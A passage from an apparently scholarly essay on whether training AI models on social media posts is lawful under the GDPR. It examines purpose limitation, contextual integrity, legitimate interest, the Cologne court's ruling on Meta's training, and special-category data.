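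Researchers who can skip the test still need a valid legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9, according to an EDPB factsheet (2026). The UK is stricter in one respect. Under Article 8A, a controller that originally collected data with people's consent cannot use the research presumption, so a hospital in that position would generally have to ask its patients again.

Under the Article 89 safeguards, researchers should use anonymous data if these are good enough for the project, and otherwise pseudonymised data. They may use data that directly identify people only if this is strictly necessary and proportionate. Depending on the risk, they may also need ethical oversight, secure computing environments, or limits on further use. In one of the EDPB's examples, an education agency lets approved researchers work remotely on coded records about pupils and download only aggregate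 results. Model training is hard to fit into such an arrangement because the weights are neither the records themselves nor, if they contain memorised passages, an ordinary aggregate.

To decide what counts as scientific research, the EDPB lists six factors:

- a methodical and systematic approach;
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field;
- results that others can verify and criticise, normally after peer review;
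- qualified researchers who are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish;
- the aim of adding to society's general knowledge and wellbeing;
- the potential to contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways.

A controller whose project meets all six factors may presume that it is research. Otherwise the controller has to justify calling it research, which is easier the more factors the project meets.

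A company's work can count as research. The EDPB accepts a drug maker's clinical trial, as well as the work of a hypothetical start-up, GSPM AI, that studies bias in generative models. The start-up works with a university, wins a grant that requires established scientific methods and ethical review, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. It may still use the results commercially. By contrast, a retailer that analyses its online customers to plan its marketing is not doing research, because its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside sees the results and the only aim is profit.

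A company that trains a commercial chatbot falls somewhere between the start-up and the retailer. It employs qualified people, works methodically and may well produce something new. Recital 159 also counts "technological development and demonstration" and privately funded work as research, but the EDPB says the term cannot be stretched beyond its common meaning. Most commercial training would have difficulty meeting the factors on independence and verification, since managers set the goal and decide what the company publishes, and outsiders cannot examine the training data. The EDPB allows some secrecy to protect trade secrets, so a closed dataset does not by itself disqualify the training as research. But a company whose main aim is to release a product would find it hard to meet enough of the six factors, and the CNIL's own tests for private research support the same conclusion.

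The harder case is a company that trains a model in a genuine study, publishes its findings and later sells access to the same model. The EDPB requires a controller that moves from research to another purpose to run the compatibility test, which should stop companies from using research to get around the rule. But it also lets GSPM AI exploit its results. If the weights contain no personal data, the company can treat them as a result and sell them. If they contain memorised posts about people like the brother, selling the model is a new use of their data and the company has to run the test.

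## Contextual integrity as a test of reuse

The GDPR's compatibility test rarely applies to a company that scrapes pages from someone else's site. Contextual integrity starts from the setting in which people shared the information, and it applies to scrapers and social networks alike. It is a theory of privacy with no legal force, but it explains more fully than the GDPR does why people might object when a post to friends ends up in a training dataset.

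### The theory and its five parameters

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Older theories of privacy focused on secrets, intimate facts or a person's control over information. They were poorly suited to street cameras and shopper cards, which record things that other people can see anyway. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum proposed instead that anyone who gathers or spreads information should respect the norms of the context it comes from.

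A context is an area of social life such as healthcare, education, friendship or politics. Its norms are social rules, written or unwritten, about who may learn what. For example, a doctor who hears a patient's symptoms may consult a colleague but may not tell the patient's employer. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) wrote that people care most that information flows appropriately. She denied that the right to privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it.

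Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information with five parameters:

- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a vote;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or a court's warrant.

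An analyst has to specify all five parameters and describe the people by their roles. We can infer what a recipient may do with a diagnosis if we know the recipient is a doctor, but not if we know them only as "Person A". Consent is one of many transmission principles. A doctor may have to report an infectious disease whether or not the patient agrees, and ticking a consent box does not by itself make a flow appropriate.

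### How to judge a new flow

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, set out the method in five steps:

1. Identify the context.
2. Describe the flow using the five parameters.
3. Identify the norms that govern such flows in that context.
4. Compare the flow with the norms. It may conform to them, breach one of them, or fall into a gap that no norm covers.
5. If there is a breach or a gap, evaluate the practice on its merits.

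The analysis ends at the fourth step only if the flow conforms. A breach is a "prima facie" violation, which counts against the new practice unless something outweighs it. In *Privacy in Context*, an essay with the same title as her later book, Nissenbaum (2007) called a breach a warning signal and accepted that people should sometimes embrace the change that caused it.

The evaluation has three layers. An analyst first considers who gains and who loses, then moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context itself. The third layer is the distinctive one. In healthcare, for example, one could endlessly weigh a patient's embarrassment against an employer's wish to hire healthy staff. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare and endangers other people too.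 The same reasoning can justify overriding a patient's privacy, as it does with infectious diseases.

The third layer can also separate two uses of the same data. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, mentions Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that drew criticism for sharing its users' data with a for-profit spin-off that made customer service AI. If the organisation had used the same conversations to train its own counsellors, it could at least have argued that this served the purpose for which people had written in. That argument is much harder to make for improving customer service.

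### The post from 2014 as a flow

The sister's post passes through three flows if a model memorises it. The last column below applies only in that case.

| Parameter | Posting in 2014 | Copying into the dataset | A chatbot repeating the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The sister | The network, or its website if a scraper copies the page | The company running the chatbot |
| Recipient | Her friends, through the network | The AI developer | Whoever typed the question |
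| Subject | Her brother, and the sister herself | The same | The same |
| Type of information | Family news about his mental health | The same words, now training text | His mental health, perhaps without the sister's worry about him |
| Transmission principle | Told among friends, who would use some discretion | Copied in bulk without notice | Released to anyone who asks |

Only the subject stays the same. The recipient and the transmission principle change most, and a norm of friendship covers both. Friends who hear that someone's brother is ill are expected not to give the story to a company or repeat it to strangers. Copying the post is therefore a prima facie violation, even if no chatbot ever repeats it.

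Because the theory treats the sender and the subject as separate parameters, one can also question the original post, in which the sister told all her friends about her brother's depression. Many families would accept her confiding in two friends but object to her telling two hundred. Even if she shared the information too widely, that would not entitle the developer to spread it further.

In the evaluation, the developer and the chatbot's users gain something from training on millions of such posts, including answers for other people with a depressed relative, while the brother carries the risk without knowing about it. The reuse could also undermine the purposes of the context. People tell friends about a family illness partly to get support, and they may stop if they expect their words to be used to train a model, though this effect is predicted rather than observed. Still, since a developer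 could leave out identifiable health stories with little effect on the model, the case for including this one is weak.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply if the network trains its own model, because it has held the post since 2014 and one could say that no new flow takes place until the chatbot answers someone. None of the theory's five parameters directly covers what a recipient does with information. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add "use" as a parameter, and that she was increasingly persuaded, partly because companies can acquire data by taking over the firm that holds them. Another solution is to say that the network received the post as a host and now takes it as an AI developer. Either way, the theory works best when data change hands, and cases like this one, where the same company changes its purpose, are where the compatibility test works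 best.

### Why public data are not free to take

Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity to oppose an argument that AI developers often make, that people who post on an open web page have given up any claim to privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, a blog post on Michael Zimmer's website (2005), quotes her claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". For example, someone walking through a park still has expectations about who is watching and what they will do with what they see.

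Her examples compare parameters. Other shoppers can see what is in your trolley, but ten people glancing at it on ten occasions is different from one company recording it every time. A street camera changes the transmission principle, because passers-by can normally see who is looking at them. In her 2007 essay she compares two ways of collecting tolls from drivers in public. A collector who took cash saw a car for a moment and soon forgot it, while an electronic tag sends the car's identity to a central database that links it to past journeys and a credit card.

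Scraping fits this pattern. A stranger who came across the sister's post in 2014 would have read it and moved on. A scraper copies it along with billions of others, keeps the copy, and passes it to engineers who have no connection with her. The open page shows that strangers could reach the post, not that every use of it was acceptable. Websites can state some conditions to crawlers in machine-readable form, but a norm can still apply when a site hasn't stated it.

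*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset called CommonPool, reaches a similar conclusion about the law. It notes that platforms often have shifting or unclear privacy settings, so many users do not realise that search engines and scrapers can find their posts. It also argues that CommonPool does not count as "publicly available" under the privacy statutes of California and Oregon. California's definition, for instance, excludes biometric data that a business collected without the consumer's knowledge. This is the researchers' interpretation, not a court ruling, and the argument is harder to make for ordinary text that someone deliberately published than for images of faces.

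EU law also protects public data, but its compatibility test starts from the controller's own purposes. Under contextual integrity, the standard comes from the setting where people shared the data, and the developer's purpose matters mainly at the evaluation stage. A scraper that copies a conversation between friends therefore gains nothing by calling the copying a new collection, because the norms belong to the friends and not to the company that hosted them. Valid consent does not settle the matter either, although it does under the compatibility test.

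### IBM's Diversity in Faces

Price (2019) reported in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* that in January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of nearly a million photographs of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with annotations describing each person's appearance.

IBM hoped that researchers could use its more varied Diversity in Faces dataset to make facial analysis systems fairer. Light-skinned and male faces dominated the existing datasets, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page by the research project Exposing.ai. Facial analysis systems made mistakes with up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, according to Santa Clara University's *Diverse Faces Diverse Lenses*.

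The pictures came from a larger set of Flickr images under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photographer's work on stated conditions. In March 2019 NBC News told some of the photographers how their pictures had been used, and they were surprised and disconcerted to learn that the annotations included facial geometry and skin tone. Greg Peverill-Conti, who had taken more than 700 of the images, said that none of the people he photographed "had any idea their images were being used in this way", according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*. CBS News reported that one woman found her picture of a school friend's family in the set.

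IBM replied that it used only publicly available images, that the project was for research and not commercial use, that only verified researchers had access, and that anyone could opt out. The opt-out worked poorly because photographers had to email links to individual pictures but could not inspect the dataset to find them. NBC News built a search tool to help them. According to *An Open Letter to IBM on Facial Recognition* (2019), which retells the NBC story, one photographer with more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset sent IBM his Flickr username, was told that the dataset contained none of his pictures, and then sent links to specific ones. A photographer later led a class action against IBM over its use of his photos and biometric data without consent.

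The Creative Commons licence is a poor answer to the privacy complaint because it concerns the photographer's copyright, and the person in the picture did not grant it. In contextual integrity, the photographer is the sender and the person in the picture is the subject, so the sender's permission is not enough. The type of information also changed, from a family snapshot to a set of measurements of each face. The recipients changed too, from friends and strangers browsing an album to researchers developing software that can recognise people.

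IBM's aim counts significantly in its favor, because people whom facial recognition misidentifies have an interest in better training data, and an analyst must consider fairness. But more accurate facial recognition is also more useful for surveillance, and the people in the photos had no say in whether to contribute to it. IBM could have pursued the same aim by paying volunteers, or at least by telling the photographers and letting them search the dataset. Because the breach was avoidable, the justification is weaker, and this weakens it more than any flaw in the aim does.

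### What research on language models has tested

Researchers now often apply contextual integrity to language models, but nearly always to what a model reveals. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) surveys tests of whether chatbots and agents share information that is inappropriate to share in a given situation. It reports that larger models and longer reasoning do not solve this problem in tests with workplace documents. Training a model to reason about contextual integrity reduces inappropriate disclosure. These tests are relevant to the chatbot's answer in the sister's case, but not to whether her post should have been in the dataset.

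Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, checked nine such works against four core claims of contextual integrity. Seven described flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow; the others used ideas such as secrecy or using as little data as possible. None evaluated whether the norms were legitimate or mentioned the method for doing so. Most used statutes or survey answers in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy, and that a survey records preferences, which are only a starting point for finding a norm.

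The most relevant experiment is by Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's conversations. They randomly varied the recipient and its location, the purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether the user knew or consented, and whether the data had been anonymised or stripped of identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate and how worrying the sharing was.

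The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 on a 100-point scale, so people generally disliked the sharing. "Training future AI models" scored 0.4 points below "improving user experience with AI", a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Advertising, research and fighting terrorism made no detectable difference either, nor did the recipient. Collecting data without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for their consent, while telling them without asking scored about the same as asking. Leaving in identifying details lowered the rating by about 2 points.

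This fits poorly with purpose limitation, which assumes that purposes matter to people, and with a theory in which the recipient matters. Nissenbaum cites two earlier scenario studies she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people pay attention to all five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that their participants may see any sharing of chats as a problem, or may care about distinctions that the scenarios left out. Even the detectable effects were small compared with how much opinions varied. The study concerned private chats, so it provides little evidence about old public posts. It does suggest that people object to training more because nobody told them about it than because of its purpose.

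Complaints on social media fit that reading. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes a user who had "only just found out" that a platform's posts had been used to train models for two years. Nissenbaum expects people to react with surprise and anger when someone breaks a norm, so such comments are evidence that a norm exists. But they come from people who chose to complain, so they don't show how many others were indifferent.

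### If norms are missing or moving

Model training is new, so there may be no settled norms for it to breach. Nissenbaum concedes that the relevant norm may sometimes be impossible to find. Under the published method of contextual integrity, a missing norm leads to evaluation rather than approval, so a developer gains little by showing that no norm for training exists yet. By contrast, *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024), which proposes a way of auditing models, uses a strict version of the theory on which only a breach of an established norm is a prima facie violation.

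Mussgnug argues that treating AI as ethically new lets people overlook norms that doctors, researchers and others have already worked out. The sister's friends had norms about repeating family news long before language models existed, and these cover the copying of her post. This seems right for information that clearly belongs to a particular context, such as medical records or messages between friends. It is less convincing for a product review or a comment under a news article, where the writer was addressing the public and there were few norms about reuse to begin with.

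Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that some technologies change the norms and values of a context so severely that contextual integrity can no longer assess them. The theory's last layer of evaluation depends on the purposes of the context, and it loses its basis if the technology changes those too. Language models may yet change the purposes of education or journalism, but they have not obviously changed those of friendship.

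Norms can also change because companies ignore them. If every platform trains on posts for ten years, people may come to expect it, and what began as a breach may become the norm. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* argues that the theory would for this reason favour data-hungry corporations if courts adopted it as a legal standard. Nissenbaum acknowledges a related criticism, that practices often become established because they suit the powerful, and hopes that the evaluation will expose such cases. That safeguard is weak if the companies do the evaluating. Fixing the date of comparison would be a stronger one. The sister's post would then be judged by the norms of 2014, when she decided what to write, rather than by norms that AI developers have since helped to create. Nissenbaum's method neither specifies a date nor rules out fixing one.

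### A model has no single recipient

Contextual integrity requires an analyst to identify the recipient's role, but a chatbot may give the same information to a doctor, a teenager or the employer of the person the information describes. A developer that publishes the model's weights cannot even list the people who might receive the information. The analyst therefore cannot say in advance whether the model's answers will be appropriate.

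Treating training and answering as separate flows removes part of the problem. In training, the post goes to a single, identifiable developer, so one can judge that flow without knowing who will use the chatbot. The chatbot's answers could go to anyone, and the norms for health information almost always rule out sharing it that widely. The uncertainty about users therefore counts against including the post.

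The difficulty remains for the great majority of posts, which no model ever repeats. Training on them slightly adjusts the weights, which are numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Nissenbaum identified a similar limit in 2019 with what she called data primitives, such as mouse clicks and raw sensor signals. People have norms about what an electrical pulse reveals, such as a search for the symptoms of syphilis, but not about the pulse itself. She did not discuss model weights, but the same point seems to apply. The theory gives clear answers about adding a post to a dataset and about what a chatbot outputs, but much less clear ones about how the post changes the weights.

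### Reasonable expectations in the law

Regulators rarely apply contextual integrity by name. They come closest to it when they ask what people could reasonably expect, as the Working Party did in its compatibility test and the CJEU did in *Digi*. Recital 47 of the GDPR also makes reasonable expectations part of the balancing test for legitimate interest.

The legal idea of expectations is weaker than Nissenbaum's idea of norms. A company can change what people expect to happen by issuing a notice or by repeating a practice until nobody is surprised. A notice alone cannot change a norm, because norms concern what ought to happen.

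## Legitimate interest as the ground for training

Once a developer has stated its purpose, and has passed the compatibility test or fallen outside it, it still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. The GDPR does not rank the six, so the basis does not have to be consent, though many people assume it does. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, a guide for users of Facebook and Instagram, wrote that the GDPR requires explicit consent for the use of personal data. Most developers choose legitimate interest, and the European Commission has proposed writing this choice into the GDPR as Article 88c, which negotiators now number 88bis.

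### Why developers prefer it to consent

The CNIL explains in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) that consent is often hard to get from very large numbers of people, or when a developer has collected the data indirectly. A social network could ask its users for consent, but it could then train only on the posts of those who said yes. Under legitimate interest, it can train on the posts of everyone who hasn't objected, which gives it more data because many people never change a default setting.

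A developer that relies on legitimate interest instead of consent has to weigh that interest against people's rights before it starts, and people gain the right to object under Article 21. This right is weaker than the power to refuse consent, because the person has to give reasons relating to their own situation and the developer can reject the objection if it has compelling grounds that override those reasons.

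In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, asked the EDPB how the assessment works for AI models. The national authorities had no common position at the time. The EDPB responded in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out three steps, all of which a developer has to pass.

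### A lawful and precise interest

The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud as examples, and the CJEU has accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify. Most training projects should therefore meet these conditions. The CNIL would exclude an interest in developing an AI system that has no connection to the organisation's activities, or one that nobody could lawfully deploy.

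The CNIL distinguishes the purpose, which is the specific reason for processing the data, from the interest, which is the broader benefit someone hopes to gain from the processing. The network's purpose might be to develop a language model that answers questions and summarises text, while its interest might be to sell subscriptions to a chatbot.

When a developer does not know how people will use its model, the CNIL recommends that it at least state whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for the organisation itself or for others. A company could meet this recommendation by accurately stating that it is building a commercial model for outside customers, but that would tell people very little about how the model will be used.

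However, both authorities hold that an interest carries more weight in the balancing step the more precisely the developer defines it. The CNIL adds that an interest as broad as "providing new services to its users" is less likely to prevail. A developer that defines its interest broadly to leave room for later uses therefore has a weaker case for using other people's data.

### Whether training needs the data

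Next, the developer has to show that the processing would achieve its aim and that no less intrusive method would work as well. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, the EDPB considers the personal data unnecessary. Otherwise, the amount of personal data has to be proportionate to the interest.

The necessity test is awkward to apply to language models. Removing any one post would make no measurable difference, so no single post is necessary, but a developer that removed every post for this reason would have nothing left to train on. It is more sensible to apply the test to kinds of data. A developer doesn't need phone numbers or credit card numbers to teach a model to write, and can filter them out at a reasonable cost.

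The outcome of the necessity test can also depend on whether the developer has a relationship with the people concerned. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the CJEU observed that the association could have asked its members first. A social network can likewise ask every user at their next login. A company that scrapes data from people it has no connection with cannot, so the test is in one respect easier for it to meet.

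### Balancing and reasonable expectations

Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB lists harms from each stage of a model's life. Collection can take away people's control over their information, and people who know that companies scrape data indiscriminately may censor themselves. A finished model can reveal what it has memorised, which can harm someone's reputation or safety. Authorities should consider how sensitive the data are, how many people the dataset covers, whether any of them are children, and how likely each harm is. The weighing also covers benefits, including those to data subjects, such as easier access to healthcare or education.

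Reasonable expectations play a key role in this step. The EDPB names these factors for the training stage:

- whether the data were publicly available;
- the relationship between the person and the developer, if there is one;
- the nature of the service and the context in which the data were collected;
- the source, including the privacy settings it offers;
- the possible further uses of the model;
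- whether people actually know that their data are online.

Telling people about training can influence what they expect, but the EDPB holds that neither meeting the GDPR's information duties nor including a line in a privacy policy is enough by itself to show that they expect it. The EDPB also cites the CJEU's 2023 ruling against Meta on personalised advertising, in which the Court doubted that "product improvement" could override users' interests, given how extensive and unexpected the processing was.

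According to the CNIL, an online coaching platform that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on its clients' conversations has to obtain their consent, because they could not reasonably expect this use. The CNIL also says that scraping a website that blocks scrapers through CAPTCHAs or its robots.txt file (instructions that tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid) always falls outside people's reasonable expectations.

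### Safeguards that can tip the balance

A developer whose interest fails the balancing test can add safeguards and repeat the test. These safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, since a company should not get credit for obeying the law. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, which suits language models because training them rarely requires knowing who a text is about. It also suggests waiting between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can exercise their rights, and accepting objections without asking for reasons. Developers who scrape data could leave out sites on sensitive subjects, respect technical signals against crawling, limit collection to certain periods, and keep a list of people who do not want their data collected.

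The list is not binding, and each authority judges case by case whether a developer has done enough. This makes the test adaptable but hard to predict, because two authorities could apply every factor correctly to the same project and still disagree about the result.

### The post from 2014 on the network that holds it

Suppose the network wants to train its chatbot on public posts, including the sister's. (If she had restricted the post to her friends, the network should lose, since the CNIL treats restricted posts as potentially private.)

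Offering a chatbot is a legitimate interest. Necessity is debatable because the network could ask its users for consent, but it can argue that those who agreed would be an unrepresentative sample. The sister could not have expected this use in 2014, which counts against the network in the balancing test. However, the network can email her, wait several weeks before training, and accept an objection without requiring reasons. With these safeguards, its interest would probably prevail over hers.

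Her brother is in a worse position, because neither the email nor the objection form helps someone without an account. The only safeguards that help him are those the network applies without being asked, such as removing names and filtering out health information. If the network does neither, I think his interests should override the network's, since the post adds almost nothing to the model and the harm to him could be serious.

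### The same post after scraping

If an unrelated AI company scrapes the page, it can more easily claim that it had no less intrusive method, because it has no users to ask. Almost everything else in the balance counts against it. The sister has never dealt with the company, and may not know that it exists or that a crawler can read her page. If the network's robots.txt file forbids scraping, the CNIL would find the use outside her reasonable expectations, however carefully the company handled her words.

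An opt-out list would help only people who had heard of the company and thought to look for the list. Limiting collection to recent pages would do more, since it would exclude a post from 2014. Filtering out health information and removing names would protect both siblings, as on the network. Without such measures, the scraper's claim to a legitimate interest should fail, and more clearly than the network's.

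The balancing test partly fills the gap in the compatibility test. A scraper that is not subject to the compatibility test must still take into account what people expected when they posted, because those expectations are part of the balancing test whoever the controller is.

### Meta's plan and the pause

The main practical test has been Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta told the DPC about the plan in March 2024 and emailed users in June about a new privacy policy, due to take effect on the 26th. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a German law professor's critical account of the litigation, describes the email as cryptic and the objection form as well hidden.

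noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, asked authorities in 11 countries to open urgent proceedings, pointing out that the policy covered non-public data as well. On 10 June Meta said that it would use only public content and would leave out content from under-age users. A few days later it postponed the training at the DPC's request. The DPC's questions to the EDPB came out of this dispute.

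Meta returned to the DPC with a revised plan after the EDPB's opinion, and on 14 April 2025 it announced that training would start on 27 May. Meta would train on posts, comments, photos and other content that adult users had made public since opening their accounts, and on their interactions with its AI features. It notified users by email and in its apps. They had until 27 May to object, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025).

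The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied on 12 May for an injunction at the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. The day before the hearing, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that Meta had made significant improvements in response to its recommendations. The DPC did not prohibit the training or rule that it was lawful, but told Meta to report in October on whether the safeguards were working. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains that such supervision is voluntary for companies and separate from formal inquiries.

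### What the Cologne court decided

On 23 May 2025 the court refused the injunction. The proceedings were urgent, so Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely than not. The court considered only the public posts, because the consumer organisation had not challenged the use of AI interactions.

The court readily accepted Meta's interest in developing an assistant that would answer questions, help plan holidays and draft texts, adapted to regional customs. On necessity, the consumer organisation proposed using anonymised or synthetic data, or training on AI interactions alone, and argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative. It also reasoned that, because the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for training, the conditions for relying on it could not be impossible to meet.

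The court agreed in part with Meta's opponents about what users could expect. People who posted publicly from 26 June 2024 onwards had to expect the training, because Meta had announced it. The court found no such expectation for earlier posts. For a long time, many users had not known what AI training was, Facebook's terms prohibited scraping, and building an AI model went well beyond the service improvements that users might expect. The court added that other AI companies' practice of scraping the web did not shape what people could legitimately expect.

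The court nevertheless allowed Meta to use the older posts. The content was already public and open to search engines, Meta had partly removed identifying details, and users could object or make their posts private. The court gave great weight to Meta's interest, citing the AI Act's aim that Europe should lead in trustworthy AI.

The court conceded that people who appear in someone else's account could not prevent the use of their data, and neither could people pictured by schools or clubs, whose accounts had no option to object. Their interests still did not prevail. The court considered the intrusion minor because information that occurs only once in an enormous dataset is unlikely to reappear unchanged in a model's answers. It left possible later harms, such as disinformation, to separate proceedings.

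### Arguments against the ruling

The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing and noted that it matched the assessments of the DPC and the EDPB. But the EDPB had only described a test, not applied it to Meta, so the agreement with the EDPB is weaker than this suggests.

Schrems relied on the CJEU's 2023 advertising ruling. The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025) reports him asking how Meta could have a legitimate interest in taking all its users' data for AI training if it had none in targeting them with advertisements. Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian consumer council, made the same comparison in its *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025), on the ground that users could not reasonably expect either use. The comparison is only partly convincing, because personalised advertising builds a profile of each user and acts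 on it, whereas training does not single anyone out. The ruling's passage on product improvement supports their case better, because it concerns a company that uses its customers' data to improve its own product.

Schrems also argued that Meta did not need everyone's data. In The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, he estimated that agreement from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would be "clearly sufficient" for learning European languages, but he offered no experiment in support. On the other side, Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knows whether social media posts substantially improve its models. Nobody had good evidence on whether Meta needed the data, which is the factual question in the necessity test.

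Meta answered that it had given users a clear way to object and accused noyb of belonging to a "vocal minority of activist groups" trying to delay AI innovation, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025).

Pesch's main criticism is that, in assessing risk, the court did not consider that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that others can use for purposes far removed from planning a holiday. This is a little harsh, since the judgment does record that the case concerned AI models available to everyone. But the court assessed Meta's interest by looking at Meta's own assistant and set later uses aside, so it hardly weighed the main source of risk. Researchers have extracted training text from several leading models, including versions of Llama, and Pesch notes that most such findings do not carry over from one model to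 another. The court therefore had limited evidence for its confidence that rare information gets lost in the mass of training data.

Pesch also reports that at the hearing the judges seemed ready to rule against Meta, and that some of Meta's sworn evidence was informal. Her sources for this are two people who attended, one of them from the claimant's side.

### After Cologne

On 27 May 2025, Meta began training, and Hamburg's supervisory authority dropped the urgent proceedings against Meta that it had announced at the Cologne hearing, for the sake of a consistent European position. heise's *Urgent decision*, a German news report, notes that the Cologne ruling is final but that the parties can still bring ordinary proceedings.

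A Dutch foundation, SOMI, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training, which was already under way. On 12 August 2025 the court rejected the application as inadmissible because SOMI had known of the plan since April and had waited too long. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. Pesch objects that Meta's description of its plans kept changing, so SOMI could not have known exactly what to challenge.

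The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since disclosed, in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach. An agent connected to someone's email also reads what other people wrote to them, and those people are unlikely to know. The DPC holds that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR", and the companies have promised not to do it. This is a published position rather than a formal decision, and the DPC did not explain which provision such training would breach. The DPC, which supervises most of the companies concerned, now treats private messages as off limits for training, unlike public posts.

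### Health, religion and other special categories

Article 9 bans processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, so a developer that passes the balancing test under Article 6 still needs an Article 9 exception to process such data.

The CJEU reads the prohibition in Article 9 broadly. Data count as health data if someone could infer a person's state of health from them, even if the inference is wrong or the controller was not looking for such information. If a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate out the sensitive data, a single sensitive item brings the whole operation under the prohibition. Any large collection of web pages or social media posts contains millions of such items, so on a literal reading, training almost any language model on the open web breaches Article 9.

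Developers rely on the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Cologne court accepted this exception for what users had publicly posted about themselves but rejected it for information about other people, since nobody can waive another person's protection.

The Cologne court also relied on a 2019 case about search engines, in which the CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only after the person concerned asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court extended this to AI training that does not target sensitive data, so the prohibition would not block the training unless a request "activated" it. It reasoned that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in Europe, and that legislators who passed the AI Act so that Europe would lead in AI could not have intended this.

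This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine can remove one result in response to a request, while the court itself acknowledged that developers can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. The brother would also have to know about the post and the training before he could request deletion. The AI Act allows some special category data in training, but only to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. One could as easily conclude that legislators deliberately chose a narrow exception. Pesch finds the court's argument especially hard to accept for a general-purpose model, which companies may later use in hiring or other decisions about people.

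The court could not refer the point to the CJEU in urgent proceedings and said it would have to consider doing so in a full case. For now, training practice is hard to reconcile with the law as the CJEU has stated it. The Data Protection Commission told companies in its December statement that they may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and secured promises from several of them. It did not say what full compliance would involve for a dataset of ordinary posts.

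### Combining data across a gatekeeper's services

The largest platforms must also comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which is part of competition policy. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies such as Meta whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 5(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its core services with personal data from another unless the user has consented. The CNIL therefore warns that a gatekeeper may need consent to build a training dataset even if legitimate interest would satisfy the GDPR.

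Meta put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset without asking for consent. The Cologne court held that this was not "combining" because the rule covers deliberately linking the same person's data from two services, as in an advertising profile, and not adding partly de-identified fragments to an unstructured pool. The rule lets "the end user" consent, which makes most sense if the combined data is about that user.

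Pesch replies that the DMA exists to prevent gatekeepers from using their accumulated data to keep competitors out, and that a training dataset drawn from two huge platforms gives that advantage. The court accepted that the case touched this purpose but held that the wording of the rule still had to cover the case. It relied partly on a short excerpt that Meta supplied from a Commission decision on Meta's advertising model, the full text of which was then confidential. Pesch points out that the decision, which the Commission published the following month, does not settle how far the rule extends.

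Both readings of the word are possible, and I find the claimants' closer to the law's aim. Its practical effect would be limited, however, because Meta could have complied by training separate models or by asking for consent to the combination. According to Pesch's sources, the judges suggested at the hearing that Meta start with one platform, and Meta answered that this was impossible.

### What purpose limitation still adds

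Purpose limitation matters even if legitimate interest can justify training, because a developer whose interest outweighs people's rights may still be using the data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

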